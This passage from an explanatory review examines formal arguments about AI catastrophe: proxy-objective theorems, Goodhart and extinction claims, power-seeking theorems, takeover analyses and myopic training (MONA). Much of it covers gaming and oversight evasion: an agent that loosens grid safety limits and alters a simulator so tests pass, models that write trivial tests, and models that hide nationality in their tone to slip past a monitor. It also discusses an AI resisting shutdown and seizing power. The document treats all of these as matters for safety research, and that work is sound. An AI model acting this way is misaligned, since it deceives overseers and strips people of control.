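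Their theorem supports numbers of this size only under extreme conditions. For each item in the plan to require a terabyte because of D, D itself must be that large. But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so reducing the primordial term from 0.01 to one in a million raises D from 2.33 bits to about 9. With a threshold of 0.5, a D of one terabyte requires a primordial term of roughly 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Destroying 99.9999 per cent of everything of value would fall far short, because an arbitrary objective would have to leave only a fraction with nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point.

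Identifying a safe outcome can also take far less information than describing it completely. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to identify one, even if a full description takes terabytes. The number of bits needed per item approaches the length of the full description only if safe outcomes are almost as rare as any single outcome. The theorem gives a minimum, so the real requirement might be far higher than the formula suggests, but showing that would need a separate argument.

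Low attainability is an easier way to reach a huge total. With D at 2.33 bits, a total of one terabyte requires an attainability of about one in 3.4 trillion. The attainability of an exact record of everything that happens to a company's software over a year is probably even lower. Whether such exact records are the right thing to count depends on the theorem's independence assumptions.

### What the independence assumptions do

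Theorem 1 assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the others. Even if two futures differed only in the time stamp of one log entry, learning that one was fine would not help predict the value of the other, so no form of learning from examples could work.

Marklund and colleagues recognise the limitation and relax it in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, but different cells remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the highest attainability of any cell. An agent now has to learn only one fact per cell.

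This can greatly reduce the minimum. Suppose one cell contains every future in which a power grid keeps running much as it does now, and a capable agent could bring about some such future with 90 per cent probability. With the other numbers unchanged, the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.6 bits. One such cell is enough because p is a maximum.

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to help this much. They consider a world without chance in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. The cell is then no more attainable than any one of its members, and the multiplier stays in the millions or billions. This assumption is hard to accept for long and detailed records. Whether one exact sequence of sensor readings can occur depends on many facts outside an agent's control, such as the weather on each day of the year, but avoiding a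 major blackout for a year doesn't depend on most of them. Very many sequences contain no major blackout, and an agent needs only one of them to be attainable, even if most are not.

Defenders of the theorem could reply that no short description of an acceptable future is safe. For example, a power grid that supplied nobody would satisfy "no unplanned blackouts." They may well be right, but this is the old worry that human preferences are hard to write down. That worry may justify many small cells, but the theorem doesn't provide them.

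Both theorems also assume that the true reward is independent of the list of outcome distributions an agent could bring about, so knowing what people like would not help predict what is possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, gives reasons to doubt this. People have long been improving the world to suit themselves, and they still are. Evolution has also fitted human needs to the environment, so people want oxygen and the air contains it. At least some of this probably affects what an agent can achieve. For example, futures with houses are easier to bring about in a world that is already full of them.

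The theorems do not support the convergence claim either. Marklund and colleagues say that no single bad outcome is inevitable and that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. In their main example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid, and its proxy is based on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The agent hasn't sought power, although the utility had already given it a lot of control. An agent with another proxy would cause a different disaster, and a safeguard against tampering with simulators might not prevent it.

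### How bad a catastrophe is in these models

An agent's performance can fall below a threshold without causing extinction or permanent loss of control, so the size of the loss needs its own measure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes one based on two values. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the orthogonal value is what they would get from a history of the world unrelated to their preferences. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value.

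In the game Minecraft, where players build with blocks, the baseline might be a city that players have improved for years and are still improving. An orthogonal history might be a random arrangement of blocks at every moment. Marklund and colleagues regard this as a catastrophe for the builders, though much better than the city they would hate most, which a malicious agent might build. The definition therefore covers the loss of what people have achieved.

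The definition of catastrophe also counts milder outcomes. In a worked example on a 48 by 48 grid, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good starting position, and the remaining 3.7 comes from improvements that people would have gone on to make. An agent that kept everything as it was would score 4.1. The definition counts the missing 3.7 as 47 per cent of a full catastrophe, even though nothing has got worse and people might resume their improvements later.

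An agent may be unable to bring about the orthogonal history from the present state. The agent on the grid moves one square at a time, so its first move can change very little, however large the gap between the two reference values. The measure describes the size of a loss but not its probability, which depends on what the agent can reach and how long it has.

### Outcomes that last only minutes

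Time does not appear in Theorem 1 of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, so an outcome could cover a century or ten minutes. But the length of an outcome matters for the premise that optimising an arbitrary objective destroys nearly all value. Marklund and colleagues don't examine short outcomes, so the following points are inferences from their definitions, not results they claim.

Suppose that an outcome and the true reward both cover the same ten minutes of a household robot's operation. A robot with an arbitrary goal might smash the plates or do nothing useful, but most of what people value would be intact at the end, so the primordial value would be close to the contemporary value. With a primordial term of 0.45 instead of 0.01, the minimum information in the earlier example drops from 2.33 million bits to about 7,000, which is less than a kilobyte. Shorter outcomes should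 also be easier to attain, which would reduce the number further. The premise would hold only for an agent able to do enormous damage within minutes, perhaps because it already controls weapons or a national grid.

However, ten minutes of action can have lasting effects. A coding agent that loosens safety limits today might cause a blackout next month. A model can include such harm if the outcome and the true reward cover many years while the proxy still scores only the first ten minutes. The agent is then indifferent between all futures that begin with the same ten minutes, so the result depends on how it breaks ties.

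When several options are optimal, the agent in the model takes the one whose outcome distribution comes first on a fixed list, which has nothing to do with what people want. Under the theorem's other assumptions, even an agent indifferent to everything would then do as badly as one that optimised an arbitrary goal. If an indifferent agent instead fell back on a default such as doing nothing, and doing nothing was the best uninformed policy, it would achieve the contemporary value without any information about people's preferences, and the theorem would be false.

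So the result covers objectives with short goal horizons only because of its tie-breaking rule, under which an agent whose objective ignores the distant future in effect picks a distant future at random. A real system whose objective ignores what happens after its task has no reason to steer later events. It could still do lasting harm as a side effect of the task, and how much would depend on what people had given it access to.

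### Objectives and systems outside the theorem

Marklund and colleagues restrict their result to consequentialist objectives, so it doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do. They think using such objectives instead would give up a lot, because much of the promise of superintelligence is in doing things that nobody knows how to do. For example, a designer who doesn't know how to find a cure for cancer can still reward one, but can't demonstrate the steps.

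The result also requires the designer to fix the proxy once, before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as the agent works, but do not establish when this would prevent catastrophe. They prove separately that a sufficiently limited agent can do better than the contemporary value with very little information about people's preferences.

The largest gap concerns companies' common practice of training a system by reinforcement learning, stopping before it has fully optimised the reward, and deploying it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. They also acknowledge that a frozen system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective while in use, and that the conditions under which it is safe remain to be worked out. These statements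 are compatible because an objective may be catastrophic when fully optimised even if the network trained on it doesn't fully optimise it. Some people worry that a frozen network may still behave as if it were optimising such an objective, and the theorem can't settle whether it would.

### Extinction in the limit

Kovarik and colleagues address extinction itself. They state their Extinction-level Goodhart's Law in a weak version, which *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, an online post that overlaps with their paper, contrasts with a uniform one. The two differ only in the order of "every" and "some":

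- Weak: for virtually every goal, some level of optimisation causes extinction.
- Uniform: some level of optimisation causes extinction for virtually every goal.

An endless list of goals shows the difference between the weak and uniform versions. The first goal becomes lethal at one unit of optimisation, the second at two, and so on. The weak version holds for this list because every goal becomes lethal at some level, but the uniform version fails because at any given level nearly all the goals are still safe. If the weak version alone were true, developers of a very powerful system might in principle find a goal that was safe at that system's strength. Under the uniform version, a strong enough system would be lethal with nearly any goal they chose.

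Neither version of the law says how much optimisation is lethal. A quantitative version would estimate this amount for each goal and how it depends on the goal's faults. The post series *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that without such an estimate, someone could accept the law and still doubt that AI is dangerous. The other proofs also don't show how close a real system is to the point where the damage becomes severe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimises for ever, Cross and colleagues let optimising power grow without limit, and the agent in Theorem 1 finds the best possible policy.

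Kovarik and colleagues doubt that better theorems of this kind would settle the matter. They compare the problem to testing a prediction that a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test this prediction, however rigorous the mathematics. Similarly, a model can test the argument for extinction only if it contains the things the argument refers to, including those that CoastRunners lacks. The model also can't treat human concerns such as happiness or harm as basic ingredients, because the argument starts from the difficulty of defining them.

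By these standards, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cannot test the argument for extinction. It treats attributes such as well-being as basic quantities, has no outcome that stands for extinction, and gives the robot no restrictions to evade. It still shows what follows once a system controls everything, but the argument for extinction also needs an account of how the system would gain that control.

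Kovarik and colleagues add two general requirements. The first is that someone designed or chose the model to represent its subject reasonably accurately. Chess, for example, is a good model of the game people play, but not of a war between medieval kingdoms. The second, needed for a rigorous proof, is that experts can find the agent's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every requirement except this last one, while simple toy problems meet it but lack most of the others. Kovarik and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that a model meeting all the other requirements would be too complicated to analyse, since each one adds complexity. Experiments are no easy alternative, because the most informative ones might require building the powerful systems whose danger is in question.

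If this is right, the lack of a convincing proof that AI will cause extinction is only weak evidence of safety, and it is not evidence of danger. Kovarik and colleagues allow that the problem may divide into smaller parts that simple models can handle, such as whether a wrong goal gives an agent reasons to take control of resources it doesn't already have.

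## What a planner adds, and where the long horizon enters

The proofs that a wrong objective leads to near-total loss assume that the optimiser controls almost everything. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why a system without that control would try to get it. It also predicts what the harm will be, which Goodhart's law does not. But it applies only to systems that choose means to ends, and some steps in the argument also require the system to have long-term goals.

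### The premises of the argument

Seven premises lead from a wrong objective to a permanent loss of human control.

| Premise | Does it need a long goal horizon? |
|---|---|
| The system chooses actions for their predicted results | No. Results a minute away are enough |
| Its objective differs from what people want | No |
| Avoiding shutdown or gaining power would help it achieve the objective | For power, yes, because the system must gain the power and then use it. Avoiding shutdown can pay off within one short task |
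| It notices this and considers acting on it | No, though it must be able to foresee the benefit |
| The benefit outweighs the risks and the system's other motives | Often. A longer-lasting benefit can outweigh larger costs |
| It seeks enough power to end human control for good | Usually. Permanent control is worth little to a system with no concern for the future |
| It succeeds | No. This depends on its abilities and on human defences |

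Even a short task can give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, but it may not leave enough time for gaining power to help. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off. Carlsmith, in an early version of his work on power-seeking, imagines an AI that must get the coffee within five minutes. If it can't take over the world in that time, doing so won't help it get the coffee.

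A short horizon limits how much power is worth having, but it doesn't remove the reason to resist interruption. If Russell's robot needs five minutes to deliver the coffee, it has a reason to block its off switch for those five minutes. It has no reason to copy itself to another computer or to stop people building better off switches next year, since neither would affect this cup. The harm can still outlast the goal, as it would if the robot caused a lasting injury to someone reaching for the switch.

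A modest task can have a long horizon if it has no deadline. Bostrom describes an AI that must make at least one paperclip. After making it, the AI keeps gathering resources to check repeatedly that the paperclip exists, because the objective still applies.

It is unclear how often developers will want systems with long horizons. Carlsmith finds this condition harder to judge than the others. He sees no strong commercial case for AIs that optimise over unlimited time, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short for large-scale power-seeking to help. But helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio would need a longer horizon.

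### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument by asking which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment.

In a simplified version of their main example, a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor. From the corridor, it must go to a library or a workshop at the next step and stay there. Each of these four states gives a fixed reward for every step the robot spends in it. Suppose that each reward, including the one for being shut down, is a random number between 0 and 1.

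A robot that looks only one step ahead compares shutdown with the corridor. Each is equally likely to give the higher reward, so staying on is optimal half the time. For a robot that doesn't discount the future, the reward from one step in the corridor is negligible. It compares shutdown with the better of the two rooms, so staying on is optimal two-thirds of the time.

For a discount factor γ between these extremes, staying on is worth (1 − γ) times the corridor's reward plus γ times the better room's reward, on a scale where shutdown is worth exactly its own reward. The corridor pays 1/2 on average and the better of two rooms pays 2/3, so the chance that staying on is optimal is:

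(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

With 99 rooms instead of two, the chance that the robot stays on rises from 50 per cent at a discount factor of 0 to 99 per cent at a discount factor of 1. More options make the robot more likely to stay on, but only if it gives enough weight to future reward. If the corridor were fifty states long, a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would stay on for barely more than half of reward functions, even with 99 rooms at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would stay on for about 80 per cent.

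The theorem doesn't depend on random rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. Without discounting, the robot shuts down only if shutdown has a higher reward than both rooms. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the library turns each assignment that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Assignments that give the workshop the highest reward favour staying on both before and after the swap, so most assignments favour staying on.

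With discounting, shutting down can become optimal for most assignments of rewards to states. The rewards 1, 0.99, 0.5 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Staying on is optimal in 16 of them without discounting, but shutting down is optimal in 14 when the discount factor is 0.3. A robot that shuts down receives the shutdown state's reward immediately and for ever, whereas one that stays on may have to pass through a low-reward corridor to reach a high-reward room.

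This is consistent with what Turner and colleagues prove. Their result about avoiding shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Another of their results holds at every discount factor, but it requires one set of options to contain a step-for-step copy of the other, which they describe as hard to satisfy. Shutdown doesn't meet this condition here because no corridor comes before it. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an online post about an earlier version of the work, describes the agents that version covered as "infinitely farsighted".

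### What "power" means in the theorem

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ, the formula is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the highest discounted total reward an agent can get starting from s, and the average is over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

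In the robot example, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 2/3, whatever the discount factor. Entering the corridor therefore always counts as seeking power, even for a short-sighted robot whose best option is to shut down. The corridor is more useful for goals in general, but that robot discounts later rewards too heavily for the corridor to be worth the wait.

Even without discounting, the action that leads to less power can be optimal for most reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions and the first for only one third. This is possible because power measures how well an agent does on average across reward functions, rather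 than how often an action is best.

Keeping options open need not harm anyone. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leaves the game stuck on one screen, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, including ones unrelated to the usual score. This kind of power-seeking can also make a robot more careful. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot moving through a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

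The theorem therefore does not predict a takeover. It covers optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, though later work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extends the theory to other decision-makers. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet understand formally when, or whether, seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else.

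### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner, writing online as TurnTrout (2020), had proposed an informal explanation of how power-seeking leads to catastrophe in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

Turner defines a catastrophe as something that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe does this to agents with many different goals, as an asteroid strike would. He thinks most human catastrophes are objective. People who still have energy, resources, time and competence can usually build something they value, even after a serious loss, so the main danger is losing those means.

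The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people can still do reasonably well in the long run if they keep control over the future. The second is that agents realistically have an incentive to take control from people only to gain power for their own goals. Together, these claims would explain why different wrong objectives lead to the same disaster.

Turner allows several exceptions. A reward function whose only optimal policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" reward function that rewards hurting people leads to catastrophe, but not through power-seeking. An AI might also cause a catastrophe without seeking power, by mismanaging a power grid and triggering a nuclear war. The conjecture claims only that power-seeking is the usual reason catastrophic policies are optimal. It concerns a single capable agent acting in the real world or somewhere similarly complex,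 so a perfect player of noughts and crosses is not a counterexample. Turner also leaves out the wider effects of many people deploying such agents.

The long horizon enters through the definition of "unaligned". Turner calls a reward function aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it remains optimal as the discount factor γ approaches 1, meaning that the agent cares more and more about the future. Suppose people want the robot at the fork to shut down, and the reward is 0.5 for shutdown, 0 for the corridor and the workshop, and 1 for the library. Staying on is then worth γ, so a robot with a discount factor of 0.3 shuts down, as people want. But staying on is better for any discount factor above 0.5, so the only Blackwell-optimal policy is to stay on, and the reward function is unaligned.

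The conjecture thus classifies reward functions by how far-sighted agents would behave under them. A short-sighted agent may behave well under a reward function that counts as unaligned, and the conjecture gives no reason to expect a catastrophe from that agent.

Joe Collman, commenting on Turner's post, pointed out another ambiguity. People teleported to the Moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily survive if they had it. Collman suggested a clearer wording of what Turner meant: if the optimal policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. This version leaves open how many unaligned goals have catastrophic policies. It would still imply that removing the incentive to seek power, for example by shortening the horizon, removes most of the danger.

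### Losing value and losing the means to regain it

A proxy can stop tracking what we value without making what we value harder to obtain. Suppose a town pays a contractor for each pothole filled, and the contractor fills shallow dents that bothered nobody. The town has wasted money and its roads are no better, but it can rewrite the contract. If the contractor also buys the region's only asphalt plant to protect next year's payments, the town can no longer get its roads repaired by someone else. Planning for payments a year away led the contractor to reduce the town's options.

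In an online discussion of this difference with Turner, a reader who had taken Goodhart's law to mean that optimising a proxy lowers the true value wondered whether the theorems supported only a milder claim, that the true value becomes harder to optimise. Turner at first thought both would happen. The reader then gave the example of an agent that maximises paperclips, which is as likely to raise as to lower a quantity that nobody is trying to influence, such as the ratio of bicycles on the Moon to flying horses. The number of happy people is different, because people have already arranged the world to keep it high and an agent with other aims could disturb those arrangements.

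Turner agreed that the true value needn't always fall, but maintained that it should generally become harder for people to raise. He calls this a fall in attainable utility, meaning how well people could do, by their own standards, from their current situation. The difference matters when people try to correct a failure. A town that notices its roads are bad can fix them if it can buy asphalt freely, but without access to asphalt, even noticing the problem immediately may not help.

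A catastrophic blackout would reduce what people can do, even without a planner. A planner adds a reason to reduce people's options on purpose, and to keep them reduced when people try to recover.

### When a reason becomes an attempt

Even a far-sighted agent with a wrong goal may decide against seeking power. In Carlsmith's analysis, that choice depends on the AI's satisfaction with its best alternative, its ambition for what success would bring, its inhibitions about the steps involved and its aversion to failure.

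He illustrates them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live on the run. To put numbers on this, suppose that her present life is worth 4 to her, the money 10 and a failed attempt −6, and that the lying and stealing needed for success cost her 3. The attempt is then worth:

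½ × (10 − 3) + ½ × (−6) = 0.5

She keeps her job. If success were certain, the theft would be worth 7 and she would take the money. If she also found a method that didn't trouble her conscience, it would be worth the full 10.

Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI takeover assume something like this last case, in which a superintelligent system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system has little risk of failure, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. The arguments then need only a weak form of instrumental convergence, because any net benefit from having taken over is enough. Without such an advantage, the whole comparison matters, and a wrong objective with a long horizon isn't enough to determine the result.

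Developers can therefore prevent an attempt either by shaping what a system wants or by limiting its options so that an attempt is likely to fail. Carlsmith notes that societies deal with crime in both ways, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. But limiting options gets harder as systems become more capable. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if AI progress were very fast, although other capable systems might by then help restrain it.

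### Useful power and catastrophic pursuit

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that supporters of the takeover argument have not established the version of instrumental convergence they need. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
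- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

An argument that power is useful doesn't show that an agent would sacrifice everything else to get it. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

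The bank example also shows a limit to the idea that a very powerful system could work around its inhibitions. The idea is plausible if the system merely dislikes certain methods, such as lying, since there may be others. It is less plausible if the system cares about what happens to people, because disempowering them is part of the outcome and no choice of method avoids it. The system would still go ahead if it cared too little about people compared with what it stood to gain.

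Thorstad doubts that ordinary misalignment would lead an AI to disempower humans. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not in a way that threatens anyone. The takeover argument requires a system that either gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or has other goals that can easily outweigh it. Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected the plan because it would cause unnecessary harm.

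This is good evidence that a language model need not interpret an instruction as literally as Russell's machine does. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do when acting on its own under pressure to get results, because a model can answer a moral question correctly and still have learned to pursue something else. Thorstad accepts that training may produce some misaligned goals that escape notice, but he argues that the claim that misalignment would be extreme needs separate support.

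### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't show that agents would try to disempower people. Showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown would only help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying. Being better placed to achieve one's goals is compatible with almost any goal, including saving whales. This objection seems right, and Turner and colleagues largely concede it in their own statements about resources and disempowerment.

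In his "Dreamland" problem, the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. With random rewards and no discounting, a robot at the fork choosing between 99 such states and the two rooms would enter Dreamland about 98 per cent of the time. If real agents would behave like this, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if real agents would see that all the dream states are much the same, we can't predict what they will do from the number of states, so counting states doesn't show that they would avoid shutdown either.

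A defender could answer that the real world offers far more outcomes that matter to an agent than any sheep-counting program does. That may be true of most goals people worry about, but it depends on which differences matter to the agent, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

Thorstad also objects to reassigning rewards. Most ways of shuffling the values that a decent person attaches to helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering an old lady would favour a crime, but this doesn't mean that the person nearly became a criminal. Upbringing and moral understanding make some values much more likely than others, and training might do the same for an AI. Turner and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions, but that designers usually try to specify a good one, though doing so may be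 hard.

Thorstad's account makes the theorem look less dependent on foresight than it is. He applies the result that holds for every discount factor to shutdown, and mentions only in a note that Turner and colleagues base their claim about shutdown on a different result, which assumes no discounting. The difference matters because, in the robot example, 14 of the 24 assignments favour shutdown at a discount factor of 0.3. An objection based on short horizons would therefore strengthen his case.

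An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), extends the criticism to a model that deals with resources directly. That model, from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise total value. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it will take that region's resources whenever they produce more value elsewhere. If it cares about the region, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

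This model comes closer to the usual fear, because the people in a stripped region lose their resources. The agent also needs some foresight, since resources taken at one step become available only at the next, so it would gain nothing by taking them on its last step. Thorstad replies that designers could give the region where people live a high weight, so that the agent would move resources towards people. The model describes what happens if designers fail to do this, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

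The 2024 paper adds that the agents in such models are clever enough to overcome humanity but don't grasp the reasons against doing so. But understanding those reasons wouldn't be enough, since an agent might know that people object and not care. Thorstad acknowledges that motivation is a separate matter and asks for an argument that capable systems won't be motivated by those reasons.

Turner and Tadepalli offered the beginnings of such an argument in 2022. They speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a capable system, so that most settings would produce a system that seeks power. Thorstad responds that this goes well beyond what they proved. Turner has also changed his view of what rewards do, and now warns in his early posts on power-seeking that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying a system's goal. On this view, rewards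 shape a system's internal workings during training, and a theorem about optimal behaviour for a reward function doesn't establish which goals, if any, the trained system will have.

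## Optimisers that care only about the near future

The robot at the fork had less reason to avoid shutdown when it discounted the future heavily. This suggests using myopic optimisers as a safeguard. These systems optimise only near-term results, such as the reward for one action or one episode. How well the safeguard works depends on which time horizon is short and on how quickly a system could gain power.

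### Four kinds of short horizon

| Limit | What the system cares about | Why it may still reach far |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The reward for the action it is taking | One action can be very large, and its reward may come much later |
| One episode | The reward that a set of actions shares | An episode might last as long as the system is in use |
| Heavy discounting | All future reward, but later reward counts for much less | A large enough prize outweighs the discount |
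| Calendar time | Whatever happens within, say, the next hour | A fast system can do a lot in an hour |

A system can be short-sighted by one of these measures and not by another. Suppose a program forecasts next year's harvest and receives its score once the harvest is in. It optimises only the reward for a single action, but that reward depends on events a year away. A trading program that optimises only over the next minute might take a million actions in that time.

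An optimiser that cares only about the near future may still think further ahead. The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses chess as an example. Finding the best move usually requires considering the opponent's replies several moves ahead. A language model that predicts the next move therefore has a reason to think ahead, even if it cares only about getting that one prediction right. But it should be unwilling to give up accuracy now for a later gain.

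### How much patience it takes to seek power

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of r at every step for ever. Alternatively, it can spend k steps gaining power, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn a larger reward R at every step. With a discount factor of γ, carrying on as usual is worth r/(1 − γ) and gaining power is worth γ^k × R/(1 − γ). Gaining power is therefore the better choice when:

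γ > (r/R)^(1/k)

The faster an agent can gain power, the less far ahead it has to look for power to be worth seeking. If power multiplies the reward by ten and takes 100 steps to gain, the discount factor γ must exceed 0.977. The agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead it looks, and here it is about 44 steps. If the agent could gain the same power in five steps, γ would only have to exceed 0.63, an effective horizon of under three steps.

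How much power increases the reward matters much less than how long the power takes to gain. If power multiplied the reward by 1,000 instead of ten, an optimiser would still need an effective horizon of about 15 steps to prefer the 100-step plan.

A fixed episode length can rule out a long plan entirely, whereas discounting only raises the reward needed to justify it. If an agent adds up its reward over an episode without discounting, the 100-step plan for a tenfold increase in reward is worthwhile only if the episode lasts at least 112 steps, and the five-step plan only if it lasts at least six. In an episode of 100 steps, no increase could make the 100-step plan worthwhile. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and no fixed limit would still choose that plan if power multiplied its reward by more than about 38,000.

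How much a time limit restricts a system depends on how fast it acts. A system that cares only about the next hour and acts once a minute can take 60 steps in that time, too few to complete a 100-step plan. If it acts once a second, it can take 3,600 steps, which is enough to complete the plan.

The calculation so far assumes that the attempt succeeds. If it succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing forever, the 100-step plan with a tenfold prize needs an effective horizon of about 63 steps instead of 44. If the chance of success is one in ten or lower, the plan isn't worthwhile even for the most patient agent. Power is also useless to a system that already receives the highest reward it can get, because R is then no larger than r.

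### What one-step training prevents

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested whether short-sighted training prevents reward hacks that take several steps. They define these as hacks in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it. MONA counts only:

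immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The agent can therefore learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, provided the overseer can understand why those steps would help.

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in episodes of only two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. The researchers had instructed it to program badly, so that training had something to improve. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on tests the model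 hadn't seen. Models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs.

In the other two-step experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model gained one point for matching the rewarded decision and lost one for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

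Ordinary training produced a higher score than that without triggering the monitor. The models had learned to convey nationality through their tone. In one example, a model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these models performed much worse. Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect their performance.

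In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent could block the camera with a box and then push in two. Agents with longer horizons did this more often. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released data for a version with neural networks. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases, and the agent trained with MONA never did.

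MONA kept agents from discovering the trick, and when Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed the habit. They also varied the number of boxes needed to block the camera. The more boxes were needed, the longer an agent's horizon could be without leading to the hack. This fits the threshold calculation, in which a plan with more steps requires more patience.

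The hacks in the programming and loan tasks needed a horizon of only two steps. Gaming a proxy can therefore take much less foresight than most plans for gaining power would. Shortening an optimiser's horizon to a few steps might rule out a slow takeover but still allow plenty of ordinary reward hacking.

### What one-step training costs and leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one action. In the programming task, a model could read the tests and write a program that just returned the expected answers. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply. The agent still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its action, whether or not the action is good. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable damage, but they don't know how small that would be for a system far more capable than people.

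The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality, so the hack returned even though the agent still optimised only one step. Basing approval on how things turn out rewards whatever produces a good score, including tricks that the overseer doesn't understand.

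An agent that relies on the overseer's judgement won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval reflects perfect foresight, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do from then on. Real overseers lack perfect foresight, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also lists a loss of performance as the drawback of myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually detect and fix.

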